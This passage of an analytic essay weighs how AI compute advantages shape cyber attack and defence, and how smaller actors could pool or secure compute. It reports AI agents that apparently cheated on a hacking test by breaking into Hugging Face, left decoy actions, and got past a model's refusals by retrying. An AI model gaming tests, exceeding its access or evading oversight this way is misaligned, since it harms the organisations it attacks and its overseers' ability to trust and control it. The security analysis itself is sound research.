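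Binder expected factories to hire more people while the boom lasted, which might give workers more bargaining power during the transition than before it. They could use it to demand shares in the new machines, or a tax on what the machines produce. But they would be building their own replacements, so they would have only a few years to do this. Owners could also move. Binder argued that if one American state regulated robots away, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and heavy taxes could have the same effect.

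## Cyber attack and defence between rivals with the same model

An actor with plenty of chips but few machines could try to break into machines that other people own. Factories, hospitals and newsrooms all run on software, which has flaws. Attackers look for flaws to exploit and defenders look for flaws to repair, so both can use the same model. If one side can search a thousand times as much, the other seems bound to lose.

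### Breunig's claim and the tests behind it

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), Drew Breunig, who writes about AI and software, argued that the owner of a system has to spend more tokens finding its flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. He compared security to proof of work, the method by which Bitcoin's computers compete to add the next batch of transactions by solving a puzzle through trial and error. Whoever can make the most guesses usually wins. If security works like that, having the same model as an actor with much more compute gives weight holders little protection.

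Breunig's evidence was an AISI test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the model has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised their token budgets, up to 100 million per attempt.

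AISI has since tested newer models, sometimes together with CAISI, its American counterpart. The table combines results collected in Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026) with those in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that finished | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
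| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models | Closed | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and extra tokens no longer helped it. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

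Kimi K3 did worse in a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 did so with none. However, Crosley reports that Z.ai released a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, at the end of August. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the same test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

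These results are weaker evidence about defence than Breunig assumed. The simulated network has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains an attack route that its designers built in. The model also starts with access to one machine. AISI measured how far an attacker gets with more tokens, but nobody in the test searched for flaws to repair, so Breunig had to infer what a defender must spend.

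### What an attempt costs

Breunig put the price of one attempt at $12,500 by charging all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output rate of $125 per million, although the input rate was $25 and most of an agent's tokens are input. According to costs AISI published in July, a run of that length cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The Opus figure is 85 cents per million tokens, far below the list price, presumably because providers charge much less for rereading stored text. None of those models finished the range. Crosley's rough estimate for Mythos Preview was a few hundred dollars.

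AISI also compared the cost of shorter hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

At these prices, even an attacker with modest means can try repeatedly. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and 44 give about 99%. An undefended network is therefore nearly as exposed to a small attacker as to one with a thousand times the chips. On a monitored network, each failed attempt may raise an alarm. In July AISI tested this on a copy of its research platform. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced monitor detected some of its aggressive behaviour, according to Crosley.

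Breunig had foreseen that falling prices wouldn't settle the matter, because they help both sides. He added that the market value of a successful attack sets the cost of defence. This weakens his claim considerably, because a defender then has to spend more than a break-in is worth to the attacker, not more than the attacker could afford. Most criminals would spend much less than their whole budget, but a faction trying to seize a state might spend almost any amount to get into the election authority's computers.

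### When there are no more flaws to find

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, thought Breunig had chosen the wrong analogy. Enough guesses will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a program contains a limited number of flaws, and repeated runs of one model eventually cover every path through the code that the model can follow. After that, extra runs add nothing because the limit is the model's intelligence. He concluded that the advantage would come from better models and faster access to them, not from more GPUs.

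As an example, he tried weaker models on the OpenBSD flaw from the dispute over Mythos. He found that they guessed at familiar kinds of error without understanding how several small mistakes combined into a serious one. Fort's one full success with a cheap model had come from a prompt that hinted at the answer.

If antirez is right, rivals with identical weights have the same ceiling, and the question is how much searching it takes to get near it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and a defender who puts in search effort x misses each of them, independently, with probability e^(−x). One unit of effort is then the amount that leaves a flaw a 37% chance of escaping notice. The defender repairs whatever turns up. The expected number of flaws left is 20 × e^(−x), and an attacker who finds every remaining flaw gets in with probability

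1 − (1 − e^(−x))^20

At x = 3, about one flaw remains on average and the attacker gets in about 64% of the time. At x = 6, the attacker gets in about 5% of the time, even with every chip in the world.

A real attacker also has to search for flaws. If the attacker's effort is y, the chance of finding a given remaining flaw is 1 − e^(−y), and the chance of getting in becomes 1 − (1 − e^(−x) × (1 − e^(−y)))^20. The table compares an attacker who matches the defender's effort with one who puts in a thousand times as much.

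| Defender's effort (x) | Flaws left on average | Chance that an equal attacker gets in | Chance that a thousandfold attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 18% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 18.1 | 83% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 62% | 64% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The richer attacker's thousandfold advantage is decisive when the defender has hardly searched, but it is worth only two percentage points at x = 3. These results contradict Breunig's rule, under which the richer attacker would win in every row. Nobody knows what a unit of x costs for a real system. At $10,000 a unit, a hospital group can afford six, but at $10 million hardly anybody can.

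Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved a more general version. They were writing about attacks on AI systems, such as text that misleads a chatbot, but the mathematics applies to any list of flaws. If each round of testing finds any given flaw with probability at least ε, the number of rounds that makes a defender 1 − δ sure of having found all N flaws is at most about

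ln(N ÷ δ) ÷ ε

For 20 flaws and a 5% risk, ln(400) is 6.0, which matches the example. For 20,000 flaws at the same risk, the logarithm is only 12.9. Because it grows so slowly, a thorough defender doesn't have to keep pace with a rich attacker. The proof assumes that every flaw has some chance of being found in every round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them.

A single repair can also fix several flaws. If each round finds one of 20 flaws at random, finding all of them takes about 72 rounds on average. If the 20 fall into four equal families and each repair removes a whole family, it takes about eight. A defender can also remove a family without finding any of its members. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of rewriting a program in a memory-safe language, which stops it from reading or writing outside the memory set aside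 for it. The FreeBSD flaw that Fort examined was of this kind. An attacker could use the same model to do this work but would gain nothing from it.

### How the example breaks down

Suppose one of the 20 flaws is a hundred times harder to find than the rest. At x = 6, the defender still has a 94% chance of missing it. An attacker who spends the same amount will probably miss it too, and gets in about 10% of the time. An attacker who spends a thousand times as much is almost certain to find it, and gets in about 94% of the time. To cut the risk from that flaw to 5%, the defender would have to search 50 times as hard.

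The compute-rich actor therefore benefits most from flaws that it has enough compute to find but the coalition doesn't. Flaws that the model can't find with any amount of compute are harmless until a better model appears. Both sides then have to search again, and whoever has the better model first can search alone. AISI described the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed ones. If the compute-rich actor is the attacker and trains the better model itself, the lag helps the attacker instead.

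The example also assumes that the defender repairs each flaw at once. In practice, repairs can lag far behind discoveries, as they did after Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview. Majumdar and Chavan treat a single open flaw as a race:

chance that the attacker wins = attacker's speed ÷ (attacker's speed + defender's speed)

If attacker and defender both take ten days on average, the odds are even, but an attacker who is a thousand times faster wins 99.9% of the time. The ratio of compute matters in such a race, as Breunig feared. Defenders can avoid many of these races by searching for flaws before release, when nobody outside has the product. Breunig expected programmers to add a stage after writing and reviewing code, in which agents look for flaws until the budget runs out.

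Once a fix is published, attackers can learn of the flaw from it and try to exploit it before others install the update. In an Anthropic experiment that Crosley describes, a small open-weight model needed eight hours and about $20 to build a working attack on a browser flaw after the fix became public. An organisation that installs updates once a month is too slow to keep ahead of nearly any attacker, and more chips to search for flaws won't solve that problem.

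Fast repair discourages attackers as well, because a break-in that lasts an hour is worth less than one that lasts a month. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker doesn't bother to search if

m × μ ≥ v × r ÷ c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, μ is the rate at which it ends a break-in, v is what access is worth to the attacker per unit of time, r is how fast the attacker finds flaws per unit of effort and c is what that effort costs. Doubling the speed of repair deters as well as doubling the speed of discovery, and repair depends more on staff than on chips. The attacker's total wealth doesn't appear in the condition at all. A compute-rich actor is harder to deter only if its searching is cheaper, which it probably is by several times, or if it wants access more. But the model describes someone who weighs costs against gains, and it may fit a criminal gang better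 than a government.

The third weakness is the number of systems, because the defender has to protect all of them and an attacker needs a flaw in only one. A defender with 60 units of effort and ten separate systems, each with 20 flaws, can search each system to x = 6, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one still has a flaw. With 20 systems, the same effort gives x = 3 for each, and at least one flaw is practically certain to remain. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across 100 systems would take about 1,060 units, compared with 6 for one system.

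Software also keeps changing. Majumdar and Chavan showed that if new features add flaws indefinitely, the defender can eventually repair each flaw and still have at least one open at every moment.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

When attacker and defender search equally hard, the attacker's chance of success is highest in the middle of the table. It rises from 18% to over 99% as both search more, then falls towards zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, predicted this pattern before capable AI models existed and called it offensive-then-defensive scaling.

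They used a simpler model, in which effort finds flaws at a constant rate until none are left. If a system has N flaws, the attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, the attacker ends up on average with

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Take N = 20. If each side has enough effort to find 5 flaws, the attacker gets 3.75 unknown ones, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. At 10 each, the attacker gets 5. At 15 each, it gets 3.75 again, and at 20 it gets none. An attacker with a thousand times the defender's effort finds all 20, so it keeps 15 when the defender finds 5, and 5 when the defender finds 15. It still gets none when the defender finds them all.

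Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one can hold the whole border. But they thought that more missiles on both sides would probably keep favouring the attacker, since defenders can't build a solid wall of interceptors. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the same worry about biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. Software is unusual because a defender can fix a flaw permanently.

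Identical weights may improve the defender's position further. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Human researchers often find different flaws, and the best evidence in 2019 suggested that defenders seldom rediscovered those that attackers had already found. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might increase the overlap, but called the short-term impact of automation ambiguous. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, so they add less to each other's searches, but the defender's copies can easily find any flaw that the attacker's copies find easily. This benefit disappears if the attacker also uses a different model, so a careful defender would search with several. Sharing a model also doesn't help with the very hard flaw in the earlier example, which only the richer side can afford to find.

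All of this assumes that defenders do the searching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that an organisation that spends nothing on defence loses to an attacker who spends anything. Free weights don't help such organisations if they never run them.

### How Hugging Face used an open model

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an intruder had reached part of its internal systems. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The agents had gained access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models.

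Hugging Face caught the agents with the help of language models, which it uses to sort through the records from its security software. A combination of unusual signals in those records exposed the break-in. Staff then needed to know what the agents had touched, and the agents had left more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys.

The security team first sent these records to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune also identified them as Anthropic's.

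Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. Agents using that model reconstructed the timeline, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the analysis stayed on the company's machines, no outside provider saw the stolen credentials. The company closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

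Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that they were its own, taking part in an internal test of hacking ability. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, which suggests that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The smaller company had therefore acted before OpenAI, which used perhaps 1.7 million H100-equivalents, knew that its own agents were involved.

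OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Breached.company counted four published accounts by the end of August, including one from the software company JFrog, and found that they agreed on the technical evidence. The accounts also corrected early reports that one agent had worked over a single weekend.

The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from weights nobody can switch off or filter. It is weaker evidence about compute, because GLM-5.2 didn't keep the intruders out and OpenAI wasn't trying to overwhelm anybody. The attackers' model was also probably better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about equal in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, then five months old. Reading the record of an attack is evidently easier than carrying one out, and the amount to read is fixed. At 1,000 tokens per action, the whole log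 is 17 million tokens, which would cost about $15 to read at Ergo's cheapest hosted price. Having agents reread everything a hundred times would cost about $1,500.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it stands to gain from its conclusion that defenders should have one ready before an attack. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice, warning defenders not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material. Providers of closed models could solve much of this problem by giving vetted investigators unfiltered access. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety filters. GLM-5.2's lack of working filters also helps attackers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but a few more attempts usually got past the refusal.

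One reader of the disclosure asked whether small organisations without a large server could defend themselves this way. Another replied, without offering a test, that four of NVIDIA's small desktop machines can run GLM-5.2 well enough for such an investigation. An organisation needs those machines, or somebody else's, only when something has gone wrong.

### Sharing the cost of defending shared software

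Most organisations run the same free software underneath their own, such as operating systems, encryption libraries and web servers. Breunig thought this made open-source software more valuable than before. He extended Linus's law, the programmers' saying that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, from eyeballs to tokens. If the companies that depend on a library all pay to search it for bugs, the library will probably be safer than anything one of them could afford to write. Willison agreed, noting that everyone who uses a library benefits from the tokens spent on securing it.

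In the earlier example, suppose that a hundred organisations use one library with 20 flaws, and each can contribute an effort of 0.06. An organisation working alone leaves about 19 flaws in place, and an attacker with a thousand times its effort is almost certain to find one. If the hundred combine their efforts, x is 6, and the chance of a break-in through that library falls to about 5% for all of them, however much effort the attacker makes. If each used separate software, the same protection would take a hundred times the total effort. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender was already everybody with an interest in repairing the flaw. That includes large companies that depend on the library, so the weight holders may be defended with much more compute than they have themselves.

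Some of the repairs may come from models the weight holders can't use. Anthropic says the organisations it allowed to use Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became public. Anyone who installs the repaired versions benefits.

However, attackers also have more reason to search a widely used library, as Breunig acknowledged, because one flaw exposes many systems. If a hundred organisations had separate, well-searched systems, each might face a 5% risk, and an attacker would usually get into a few. If they shared one library, the attacker would usually get into none but occasionally into all. A compute-rich actor that finds a flaw in software it uses would normally want it repaired, but open-source licences let it quietly repair its own copy and keep the flaw for use against everyone else.

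A shared search doesn't cover what each organisation adds for itself, such as its payroll system, its passwords and the permissions it gives to staff. SANS ISC's advice after the July attack concerned these, and included limiting what each account can reach and replacing credentials often. Checking them costs little. In the July test of its own platform, AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens, and one model found a serious chain of weaknesses for under £150. Sorting the important reports from the noise, however, took the time of AISI's most experienced engineers. A coalition that pooled only its chips would still need such engineers, volunteer maintainers with time to check repairs to the shared software, and administrators who install the repairs before attackers work out what changed.

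## Pooling the compute of many weight holders

The coalition's compute may be spread over thousands of machines in offices, universities and homes, not gathered in one place as the thousand-to-one example assumes. Few of those machines can hold Ergo. The best gaming cards have 32 GB of fast memory, so the 626 GB default file would need 20 of them. The members can either spread one model over many machines or send each request to a member with enough hardware to run the whole model.

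### Splitting one model across the internet

A language model consists of layers that process text in a fixed order. Petals, which researchers from Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities released in 2022, puts different layers on different people's machines. As *Petals* (2022) and Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, explain, the system writes each token like this:

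1. Each volunteer's server loads a run of consecutive layers and announces them in a shared directory.
2. The user's computer measures the delay to the servers and picks the fastest chain that covers every layer.
3. The user's computer turns the latest token into a list of numbers and sends the list to the first server.
4. Each server runs its layers and passes on its result, which is only a few kilobytes.
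5. The last result returns to the user's computer, which works out the next token and starts again.

The user needs little hardware. For BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, an ordinary computer with 12 GB of memory was enough.

Each server also keeps a record of the text so far, so only the newest token has to travel. If a server drops out, the user's computer resends its earlier inputs to a replacement. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of BLOOM by making one transfer in a hundred fail. Over a text of 128 tokens, the failures cut the speed from 11.4 tokens a second to 3.4. They cut the speed of a system that restarted after every failure from 17.1 tokens a second to 0.18.

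The main drawback is delay. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give the time for one token as

t₀ + (N − 1) × t₁

where N is the number of machines, t₀ is the computing time and t₁ is the delay on each link. A chain of 20 machines has 19 links, and the trip back to the user makes 20 hops. At 50 milliseconds a hop, each token takes a full second before any machine has computed anything. That is about 45 words a minute. An agent that has to write 20,000 tokens would need five and a half hours, compared with about ten minutes at 35 tokens a second.

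The chain can work on other requests while one token is in transit. If it handles 500 requests at once, it writes 500 tokens a second in total, although each user still gets only one a second. This suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as translating an archive overnight, but not an agent that has to take several hundred steps in order. Faster GPUs wouldn't help the agent, because nearly all of the second each token takes is travel time.

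One remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them all in one trip. Song and colleagues' models accepted about four tokens per trip, which would bring the 20-hop chain to roughly four tokens a second. They measured a speed-up of at most about 2.6 times, using models of 8 billion weights on data-centre GPUs joined by very fast links. Most of the researchers worked for a company that builds pooled networks.

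Guessing can slow the system down on slower links. Chen, Duan and colleagues found that at 250 megabits a second the extra data cut their system's output from 95 tokens a second to 75, even after the system had discarded the least likely guesses (*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, 2026). Long prompts can also take a long time to send. In their tests, each token took about 13 KB per hop, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens would take 104 MB. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second needs 42 seconds to send that, and a chain of 20 such homes could need 14 minutes unless they sent it in overlapping pieces.

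A model that refines a whole passage in a single trip through the chain might avoid the problem. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes one. On three machines joined by the public internet, a version with 51 billion weights produced about 24 tokens a second, while an ordinary token-by-token chain produced fewer than three with much smaller models. But the weights were random numbers, so the test measured only speed. Toth and Oprisa also work for the company developing the method. The method would not speed up Ergo, which writes one token after another.

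### Sending whole requests to whole models

In the second design, each member runs a complete model and reports how busy it is. A scheduler sends each request to a member with spare capacity, which writes the entire answer before returning it. The request and the answer each cross the internet once, so a delay of 50 milliseconds per trip adds a tenth of a second to the whole job instead of a second to every token. If the member goes offline before finishing, the scheduler sends the job to another member.

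In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined the two designs. Their scheduler splits a model only when necessary, uses as few machines per chain as possible and keeps each chain within one region. They reasoned that adding a machine to a chain delays every token, while adding another complete chain increases capacity. They tested the system on seven gaming graphics cards running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Under the heaviest load it finished 0.40 requests a second, against 0.11 for an earlier system. They call the machines volunteers' nodes, but their description of the experiment puts them in data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds between them.

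The next table gives measured speeds for split models. The last row comes from *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, in which Cunningham (2026) divided a small model between a home computer and one rented GPU.

| Test | Machines | Model size (weights) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues, 2023 | 14 small servers in Europe and North America | 176 billion | 0.83 for one user |
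| Borzunov and colleagues, 2023 | 10 gaming cards, 100 ms simulated round trip | 176 billion | 0.34 for each of ten users |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 3 GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada | 30 billion | 108 in total, about 3.4 for each of 32 requests |
| Cunningham, 2026 | 1 home GPU and 1 cloud GPU, about 80 ms round trip | 7 billion | 8.7 to 9.3 for one user |

The newer systems are faster partly because they use smaller models and shorter chains. None of the four comes near the 35 tokens a second that a data centre can give each user, and all their models are much smaller than Ergo.

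A member therefore gains a lot by having its hardware in one place. An office that connects several machines by cable can act as a single host, because a hop inside a building takes well under a millisecond. People with one gaming card can still host a whole smaller model, since 30 billion weights at 4 bits each take about 15 GB. They give up some quality (q in the earlier formula), which may not matter for simple jobs such as sorting documents.

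### How large the pool could be

Folding@home is the best precedent for mobilising volunteers. The project simulates how proteins move, and in early 2020 it asked people to lend their computers for coronavirus research. Within about three months it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. Its scientists estimated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS (about a billion billion calculations a second) from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores. Roughly 15,000 H100s would match that peak at the same numerical precision.

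The problem suited volunteers because the scientists could cut the simulations into pieces that each fitted on one machine and ran for hours without contact with the others, as in the whole-request design. Even so, the project at first ran short of work to hand out because its servers couldn't keep up with the offers of help. The number of active machines later fell far below its peak.

We can estimate a similar pool for AI by assuming that two million people own a gaming card with at least 24 GB of memory. That number is a guess, equal to about 1.5% of the 132 million people who used the games shop Steam each month in 2021. Such a card is about a third as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The table compares the pool with the roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference in 2025.

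| Share of owners who join | Cards | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 6,700 | 130 to 1 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 67,000 | 13 to 1 |
| All | 2 million | 670,000 | 1.3 to 1 |

Folding@home suggests that something like the middle row is possible in an emergency, when people have a cause and little else to do. In ordinary times the first row is more likely. Salad, which rents people's idle graphics cards, lists over 60,000 active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, though many presumably have less than 24 GB of memory.

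The table greatly overstates what the cards could do with a model as large as Ergo. Suppose the 200,000 cards form chains of 40. Each chain has 960 GB of memory, and Ergo's weights take up 626 GB. If each request needs 280 MB for its running record, as Epoch AI calculated for a model of similar size, the remaining 334 GB can hold about 1,200 requests. Forty hops take two seconds, so each request gets at most one token every two seconds. That limits a chain to about 600 tokens a second and all 5,000 chains to about 3 million.

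A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs generates about 420,000 tokens a second on prompts of the same length. The volunteer pool would match about seven such racks, and a data centre with 1,000 racks would produce about 140 times as much as the pool. Faster links with hops of 10 milliseconds would raise the pool's output fivefold, and successful guessing would also help.

Small servers do much better. A thousand universities, hospitals and newspapers might each own one eight-GPU server with enough memory for the model. If each matched the 8,600 tokens a second of DeepSeek's servers in 2025, together they would write 8.6 million, nearly three times as many as the 200,000 gamers. A lone server probably wouldn't match DeepSeek's, which shared the work among themselves. A newsroom with one server faced a ratio of about 109,000 to one against OpenAI, which would fall to 109 to one if a thousand such newsrooms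 pooled their servers. So a coalition that wants to run the largest models should recruit institutions with servers before gamers.

### Trusting strangers' machines

A member could save money by running a cheaper model and claiming that it ran Ergo. The pool can catch this by secretly repeating a small share of requests on other members' machines and comparing the answers. If it repeats 1% of them, a member that always cheats has only a 5% chance of going undetected after 300 requests. One that cheats on a tenth of its requests has the same chance after 3,000. The comparison has to allow for some differences, because different GPUs round numbers differently and honest members may not produce identical text.

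Checks like this work only if cheaters can't come back under another name. Pools open to strangers usually require a deposit, which cheaters lose. A coalition of known institutions can expel a member that cheats, which is another reason to start with such institutions.

Sabotage is a greater danger when a model is split across machines, because one bad machine can spoil the whole chain's answer. If 5% of members are saboteurs and the pool chooses machines at random, a chain of 20 has only a 36% chance of containing none. A request that goes to one member has a 95% chance of reaching an honest host. Sending it to three members and taking the majority answer raises the chance of an honest result to about 99%, but takes three times the compute. An opponent could also flood the pool with pointless requests, since sending a request takes much less compute than answering it. The pool would need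 accounts and quotas, which again require it to know who its users are.

Privacy is the hardest requirement to meet. A member that runs a whole model can read every request it receives. Splitting the model hides only part of the text, even though the strangers' machines handle only lists of numbers. In Cunningham's tests, an attacker could recover about 59% of the tokens from those numbers when the user kept two layers on their own machine and 35% when the user kept eight.

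Those results assume that the attacker doesn't have the weights of the layers that users run at home. With an open-weight model, anybody can download them, and Cunningham acknowledged that this substantially weakens the protection unless users first fine-tune their own layers. Publishing the weights lets strangers pool their machines but also makes it easier for them to read one another's text. Cryptographic methods that hide the text better often make a model 100 to 1,000 times slower.

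A newsroom therefore shouldn't send a leaked document to a pool of strangers. It could use the pool for published accounts, court judgments and company registers, and keep the leak on its own server. An actor with its own data centre doesn't face this restriction.

Payment is simpler among members who know one another. Each could earn credit by running other members' requests and spend it in a busy week. A graphics card that draws 450 watts uses about 11 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $1.60 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so some owners would lend one for free, as Folding@home's volunteers did. A hospital that needs an answer by morning, however, would want a contract.

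The members also have to agree on a purpose. Folding@home's volunteers could leave that to the scientists, and few people objected to research on a virus. A pool meant to restrain powerful actors would have to decide whether a particular government had abused its power, even if some members supported that government. Disagreement disrupts the whole-request design less, because each member can refuse jobs on its own machine while the rest carry on. In a chain, one refusal stops the model from running until the pool finds a replacement for the missing layers.

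### Networks that pay in tokens

Some networks pay members in cryptocurrency to encourage them to keep their machines available after enthusiasm fades. Toth and Oprisa's survey includes Bittensor, in which some participants produce AI output and others score it for rewards, and markets such as Akash and io.net, where people rent out GPUs.

Gonka is a network built for inference. Its founders, the brothers David and Daniil Liberman, modelled it on the way Bitcoin uses payment to attract hardware. In U.Today's *$50 Million Fundraising, ChatGPT Competition and Decentralized AI*, they said the network opened at the end of August 2025 and gathered the equivalent of over 10,000 H100s in the following months.

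If that figure is right, OpenAI's inference compute was about 87 times Gonka's, a far smaller gap than in the thousand-to-one example. But the figure comes from people who gain if the network grows, and it measures capacity rather than useful work. Tom's Hardware reported a preprint's claim that Pearl, another network of this kind, had done no useful AI work.

The brothers made their political argument in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* (Liberman and Liberman, 2026). They compared cloud companies to Facebook, whose control of users and their connections let it copy and outgrow Snap, where they had worked. They argued that an open network can limit what the largest cloud companies charge or forbid by making them optional, even if it doesn't beat them. This resembles Alderson's point about cheap alternatives, and it depends on the network having room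 for customers who leave. A network of 10,000 H100s could absorb a few newspapers but hardly a large bank.

The founders also described their partners as infrastructure operators who are good at building data centres quickly. The machines may therefore belong to a moderate number of professional firms, which would be easier for a government to find than 200,000 gamers.

Networks that reward compute are also vulnerable to an opponent that has much more of it. An actor with OpenAI's inference fleet could match all of Gonka's compute with about 1.2% of its chips. By contributing more than that, it could take most of the rewards, withdraw once others relied on the network, or, if votes are proportional to contributed hardware, outvote everyone else on the rules. Giving each known institution one vote avoids this but closes the network to strangers.

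### Public inference services

A government could buy chips and let schools, hospitals and small firms run open-weight models on them. France's state digital agency offers public bodies access to open models through a service called Albert. In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025. A nonprofit project called Public AI runs it for the public. By late 2025, India had assembled more than 38,000 GPUs, which startups and researchers could rent at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

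India's programme shows that public money can buy compute on a large scale. Even if all its GPUs were as fast as H100s, which they aren't, OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 would have been about 23 times as large as the programme's. Renting 8,000 H100s at October's average price would cost about $190 million a year. Many national governments could afford this, and it would give a country as much compute as the thousand newsrooms together, without any newsroom having to host strangers' requests. A public service also keeps its servers busier than a thousand separate owners would, so each token costs less.

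Relying on a public service is risky when the government itself needs checking. The ministry in the newsroom example could read the newsroom's requests or close its account. A service run by an independent board, as some public broadcasters are, would be safer, and so would one belonging to a city or university. A newsroom might do best with an account on another country's service. A public service works well without these precautions as a check on a company that raises prices or cuts off rivals.

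### When somebody cuts the supply

So far the stronger side has only had more compute, but a hostile one might also try to take the coalition's away. Providers of cloud services have withdrawn them from customers many times:

- In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, days after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler stayed offline for about a month.
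- In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had placed under sanctions, lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.
- In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.
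- In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that Israeli military intelligence had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

The first three cases show how exposed those who rent compute are, although Nayara's shows that a court can help where judges are independent. The Israeli case shows that renting can also restrain a powerful body, because it too can lose its compute. An actor that owns large data centres, such as a big technology company, can't be restrained this way.

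Governments have also cut networks. Egypt disconnected almost all of its internet for five days in January 2011, and Iran did so for about a week in November 2019. A model split across machines in many homes would stop at once in such a shutdown. An eight-GPU server in a newsroom would still work for the people in the building, and because it needs only about 10 kilowatts, a small diesel generator could keep it running through a power cut. A site as large as Colossus 2 would be much harder to keep running if somebody else controlled the grid.

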